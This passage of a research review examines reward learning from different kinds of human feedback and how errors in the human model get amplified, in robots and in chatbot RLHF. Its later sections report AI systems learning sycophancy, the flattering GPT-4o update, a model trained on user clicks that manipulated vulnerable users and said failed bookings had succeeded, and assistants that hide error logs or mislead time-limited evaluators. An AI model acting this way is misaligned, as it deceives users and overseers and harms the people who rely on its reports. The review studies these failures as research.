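The experiments also agree that combining kinds of feedback helps only sometimes. When Metz and colleagues averaged the reward functions from all six kinds, the result matched the best single kind in a running task but not in a walking task. In an earlier trial with running, corrections performed worst, and averaging them with stronger kinds weakened the result. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its kinds alone, and combinations of three did better when they left corrections out.

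### How much one piece of feedback rules out

A demonstration may be dangerous for the same reason that it is useful. Larian and colleagues measured how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions when the person giving it never makes a mistake. They assume that the return of a run is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on lava. Each choice then gives the learner an inequality,

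w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0,

where Φ lists the features of a run and w holds the unknown weights. The learner keeps only the weights that satisfy every inequality.

In a small grid, demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions at every amount tested, from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback. Comparisons came next, followed by corrections and then stops. A single demonstration excluded most reward functions because it shows which action was chosen over every alternative at every step. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only at 15 or more pieces of feedback.

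Larian and colleagues proved that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possibilities most, apart from degenerate cases. An ideal demonstration, correction or stop amounts to a comparison between two runs, so comparing every possible pair also supplies all the information in the other three kinds of feedback. Stops are especially limited because they can reveal only how the features along a single run trade off against one another.

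This ranking concerns information, and Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work, but the ranking suggests what happens when the person makes mistakes. A ten-step demonstration with five possible actions per step produces 40 inequalities, while a comparison produces one. If the person gets each choice wrong 5% of the time, 5% of comparisons will be wrong, but about 40% of these demonstrations will contain at least one mistake. A learner that treats every choice as perfect may exclude the true reward function after any demonstration that contains a mistake.

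A demonstration is riskier than a single comparison, but not necessarily riskier than enough comparisons to provide the same information. Ten comparisons together would carry the same risk as one demonstration.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a similar reason to combine kinds of feedback. It proves that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, if each resolves something the other can't. It also observes that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities within one environment. The theorem covers only ambiguity, so it doesn't show that combining sources helps when one of them contains errors that the learner doesn't expect.

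### When the kinds disagree, and when they share a mistake

Suppose the owner of the cup-carrying robot says going around the rug is better but walks straight across it. If the robot assumes β = 1 for comparisons and β = 3 for demonstrations, one such walk cancels three comparisons. If the owner's β when walking is really 0.1, because they are usually thinking about something else, the walk should cancel only a tenth of one comparison.

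Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that a learner should become less certain when its sources conflict. Their example is Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in. Her words, her behaviour or both are misleading, and the learner cannot tell which. If it multiplies the probabilities from the two sources as usual, every reward function is very unlikely according to at least one of them, and the rescaled result is probably meaningless.

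Their method begins with two reward functions, one from each source. It simulates behaviour that follows each of them part of the time, in varying proportions, and infers the reward functions that would explain the mixtures. These inferred reward functions cover a range between the two originals. They proved that acting on any reward function in the range earns at least as much true return, on average, as acting on the worse of the two originals. This limits the damage from a bad source, but the robot may still do worse than if it had followed the good one.

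In a toy kitchen, when one source favours cake and another favours toast, the ideal response is to make dough, which both need, and then wait for more information. Robots using the tested method usually did this, although some did nothing. Each test involved only two reward functions.

The method relies on the sources disagreeing when one of them is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that if both sources support the same undesirable behaviour, a learner that trusts their agreement will adopt it.

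In one simulation from *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot arm used six pieces of feedback to learn to carry coffee. It did better with two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons than with six of one kind or three each of two kinds. The paper also describes a hypothetical person who can't reach across a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. That person could still compare two complete runs correctly, and the paper proposes that a future learner could use such differences to work out which kind of feedback is biased.

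In another simulation, the error affected every kind of feedback. Each of 500 simulated people cared about three features of the robot's movement, but one learner's model contained only two of them. This learner received one demonstration and then ten comparisons, and its performance got worse as the comparisons came in because it attributed preferences about the missing feature to the two in its model. A learner that built its reward function without a list of features did better in this case, but worse than the learner with the list when the list was complete.

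## Does the picture change for large language models?

Chatbot developers collect several of the same kinds of feedback as robot designers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual stages. People write good answers to sample prompts, and a language model learns to imitate these demonstrations. People also compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Once the chatbot is public, users add ratings by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

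Misreading a demonstrator does less harm with language models than with robots that infer a goal. A language model trained to imitate a hurried writer will pick up sloppy habits, but imitation training doesn't infer a preference for sloppiness and then optimize for it. Comparisons and ratings, however, are used to learn a reward function, and the model is then trained to give the answers that score highest under it.

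### How training magnifies a small error

That search tends to find the places where the human model is wrong. Suppose 99 of every 100 answers from a language model are honest, and their true and learned rewards are both 1. The remaining answer flatters the user by confirming a mistake. Its true reward is 0, but annotators like it, so its learned reward is 3. On average, the learned reward is wrong by only 0.03. Suppose the developer then uses best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest learned reward.

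| Answers to choose from | Chance that the user gets flattery | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.53 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of such training:

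new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(t · learned reward),

where t sets how hard the training pushes. In the example, flattery makes up 7% of answers at t = 1, 36% at t = 2 and 80% at t = 3.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues proved that training increases it exactly when, among the original model's answers, agreement correlates positively with exp(t · learned reward). If the reward model scores corrections higher than agreement, the same training makes the language model more honest.

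The direction can also change with t, because a few very high scores matter more as training gets stronger. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time and corrects it the other half. One agreeing answer in ten scores 5 and the other nine score 0, while every correction scores 1. Corrections score higher on average, so training at t = 0.1 lowers the rate of agreement to 49%. At t = 1, training raises it to 85%. A bound on the average error in the learned reward therefore gives little protection once training has moved the model towards answers that used to be rare.

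### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N made the chatbot agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or correct, so the share of affected prompts might differ for answers written without those instructions.

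They also traced the problem to annotators. Let p be the probability that annotators prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correction. If a Bradley–Terry model can fit the annotators' choices, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over such pairs is positive. Corrections can therefore score higher on average even when annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose annotators prefer one agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The average is then −0.09, so the corrections score higher on average.

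If no Bradley–Terry model fits, the gap in average scores can fall short of the annotators' bias by at most

ε / (δ · (1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the shortfall is at most 0.22. The reward model is then certain to favour agreement if annotators consistently prefer it more than 56% of the time. If the probabilities range from 1% to 99%, the guarantee requires a preference above 88%.

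Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they did not test the penalty in training. They also conjecture that annotators who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because these annotators may share the mistake in the prompt. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also judging answers to their own prompts.

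### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

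The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

When a reward is a weighted sum of signals, a small change in one weight can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the click signal gives it 2 points less. If clicks are added with a weight of 0.4, the honest answer's total reward is 0.2 higher. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer's total is 0.2 higher, and training favors flattery.

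Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead.

The case shows that clicks can be a poor guide to what is good for users, but it doesn't show that ratings are worse than comparisons. OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a separate measurement of the clicks' effect. Its user trials also draw on side-by-side comparisons, so asking the same users to compare answers might not have revealed the problem.

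An earlier experiment had isolated the effect of clicks, though only with simulated users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to act on harmful desires and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. In the therapy conversations, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, it learned to target them using cues in their background while behaving normally with everyone else. An error confined to 2% of users can therefore cause serious harm without much effect on the average.

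Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four scenarios is unrealistic. The experiment shows that training on clicks can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often this would happen with real users.

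### Evaluators who see only part of the work

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant that installs software can hide its error messages. A standard learner's conclusions then depend on how suspicious the user is. Suppose a visible installation failure is worth −5, a hidden one is worth −6 because the user doesn't know to fix it, and not trying is worth 0. A user who sees an empty log and thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely will value the run at −3. The learner assigns this value to the hidden failure, so it prefers hiding errors to showing them. It ranks the two correctly only if the user thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above five in six.

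Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Some installers print nothing when they succeed, and a user may take the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print long logs that the user would rather not see.

Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. They proved that if what happens fully determines what the user sees, and none of the policies that look best to the user is actually best, then each of those policies shows at least one of the two failures compared with a policy that is actually best.

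A learner can do better if it is given what the user believes after seeing each log. In four toy cases, the standard learner never found the best policy, while a learner given this information found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. They proved that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The inferred returns degrade gradually in this case, but the designer needs to start with a good model of each user's beliefs.

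*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that ordinary training can exploit real people's limited view. Evaluators had three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long story. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before reinforcement learning and 65.1% after it, while the model's accuracy barely changed.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the reward model never saw the story and the language model saw only its beginning. In 86% to 88% of examples, the shortened text lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they supplied full stories, switched to a newer language model and made other changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

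When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the misleading answers. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, and they reran only one of the two versions of the story experiment, the one that used a general-purpose reward model. The original figures are weak evidence about ordinary chatbot training, although the incentive to mislead evaluators is real.

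More recent work tries to change what people know when they give feedback. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulation of what happens after they follow a chatbot's advice. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on this delayed feedback served users better than training on immediate feedback. A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that preferences also depend on what people believe the system can do. Someone may prefer a short, difficult path because they expect the trained system to follow it perfectly, although a longer path would be better for a system that makes mistakes.

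### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Even people who see the whole answer may give conflicting feedback in different formats. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual chatbot answers and separate comparisons of the same answers, then checked whether the scores agreed with the comparisons. The table covers 500 pairs of answers judged by people and about 42,000 judged by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

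| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Same verdict expected by chance | 33% | 38% |

The last row shows how often the verdicts would have matched if the two formats had been unrelated but produced the same totals of ties and wins. The actual agreement is only slightly higher.

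For GPT-3.5-Turbo, this disagreement is serious self-contradiction, since the same model gave both the ratings and the comparisons. For people, it may partly be disagreement between different annotators. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Agreement between people's ratings and comparisons, scored the same way, was 63.1%. Changing the feedback format therefore caused no more disagreement than changing the annotator.

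The evaluation format still affected which chatbot seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these answers with those of a reference model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 4.3 points and training on ratings by 5.0. A developer who evaluates chatbots with comparisons may therefore favour training on comparisons only because the two formats match.

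In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same people used both formats, though they judged Chinese paintings instead of chatbot answers. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of them. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.795 when the rankings were based on comparisons and 0.697 when they were based on ratings. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used equal numbers of judgements from each format.

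However, comparisons did not show where a painting belonged on the 1-to-5 scale. Zhao and colleagues anchored the scale with paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. These anchors reduced the average difference between two methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.282 to 0.157 points.

Comparisons can also produce a winner when two answers barely differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small language models as judges. On a 10-point scale, their average scores for two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the judges had to choose between the answers, they often chose a different winner when they repeated the comparison.

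### Annotators who want different things

The Bradley–Terry formula describes one person, or many people who want the same thing. Suppose a chatbot can answer health questions casually or cautiously. Seventy percent of annotators are healthy and consider the casual answer better by 1. The other 30% are seriously ill and consider it worse by 5. Everyone chooses with β = 1, so healthy annotators pick the casual answer 73% of the time and ill annotators 0.7% of the time. Overall, the casual answer wins 51.4% of comparisons.

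A learner that treats these as one person's choices infers that the casual answer is better by 0.055. If we can add up the two groups' values, that answer is worse by 0.8 on average. Adding more annotators in the same proportions would not correct this. Training also turns a nearly even split into a one-sided policy. If the original model writes both kinds of answer equally often, best-of-16 will return a casual answer almost every time.

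Ratings could solve the problem if everyone used the scale in the same way. Suppose the 70% of annotators who are healthy give the casual answer 6 out of 10 and the cautious one 5, while the 30% who are ill give them 1 and 6. The averages are 4.5 and 5.3, so the cautious answer wins. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the result depends on the lowest score people approve. If they approve anything that scores at least 5, the cautious answer wins by 100% to 70%. If they require a 6, the casual answer wins by 70% to 30%. Whitfill and Slocum prove that order alone cannot always identify the best model, because it also leaves out how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

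Mixed groups can also make choices that no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce. Suppose half the annotators value three answers at 4, 2 and 0, while the other half are indifferent. Together, they choose the best answer over the middle one 69% of the time, and the middle one over the worst equally often. Scores that match these two rates predict that the best answer will beat the worst 83% of the time, but the annotators choose it only 74% of the time. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer showed the annotators.

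Estimating how far to trust each annotator can make matters worse. A method like that of Hosseini and colleagues, which trusts annotators who agree with the majority, could treat the ill annotators as hostile and reverse their answers. Conversely, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may make the same errors, which checks based on agreement will not remove.

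### Correcting feedback with a few reliable labels

Labeling error rates also vary between prompts. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two examples. In the first, the user asks to move a meeting to 10 a.m., and a reply that says 2 p.m. is plainly wrong. In the second, the user asks for support, and one reply is practical and the other sympathetic, so neither is plainly wrong. Many methods for correcting noisy labels assume the same error rate in both cases.

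Their method estimates two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that people reject it if it is good, and ν, the chance that they approve of it if it is bad. It then replaces each label r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, with

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If μ is 20% and ν is 10%, approval counts as 1.29 and rejection as −0.14. On average, a good answer then scores 1 and a bad one scores 0, as they would without errors. The method estimates the rates by adjusting them until the corrected labels match a small set of reliable labels on similar answers. A second formula applies the estimated rates when training the reward model.

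Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping some of the rest at rates that depended on the answer. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
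| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best earlier method with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement on HelpSteer was possible without clean labels, and the best method without them did better than several older methods that used them. The correction also improved the chatbots trained with these reward models. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's safety score was 0.665 without correction and 0.794 with CleanRM.

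These results cover approve-or-reject ratings with simulated errors, and the method has not yet been extended to comparisons. The correction would also work poorly when flattery strongly affects ratings. Suppose users approve of 95% of good flattering answers and 90% of bad ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is only 0.05, so approval counts as 2 and rejection as −18. A small error in the estimated rates would change these values greatly.

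Clean labels also require someone to decide what counts as an error. In the request for support, Pan and colleagues treat the practical reply as the true preference and choosing the sympathetic one as noise. Annotators who wanted sympathy might disagree. A few reliable labels can correct misclicks, but when people want different things, relying on those labels imposes the preferences of whoever supplied them.

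### A test under the same misspecification

None of these studies introduces the same known misspecification into several kinds of feedback and compares the resulting language models. Bansal and colleagues come closest, but they compared feedback formats without adding an error. Research on free-text critiques also lacks such a test.

A suitable experiment would need tasks where researchers can measure answer quality independently of the feedback, such as programming tasks with thorough hidden tests. The same people would write answers, compare them, score them and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Researchers would then introduce one error at a time, for example by hiding part of the assistant's log or giving participants a false belief about the task, without changing each learner's human model from the one used for fully informed people. It would be fairer to compare feedback types using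 equal annotation time than equal numbers of labels, because writing an answer takes much longer than clicking a button.

The researchers would also have to train against each reward model at several strengths, since the ranking of the methods could change as the training gets stronger. Evaluators with full information would need to judge the final answers by a standard that favours neither ratings nor comparisons. Written answers need separate treatment because imitation produces no reward model to train against. The researchers could still compare all the kinds of feedback by how much of the improvement over the original language model remains despite the error.
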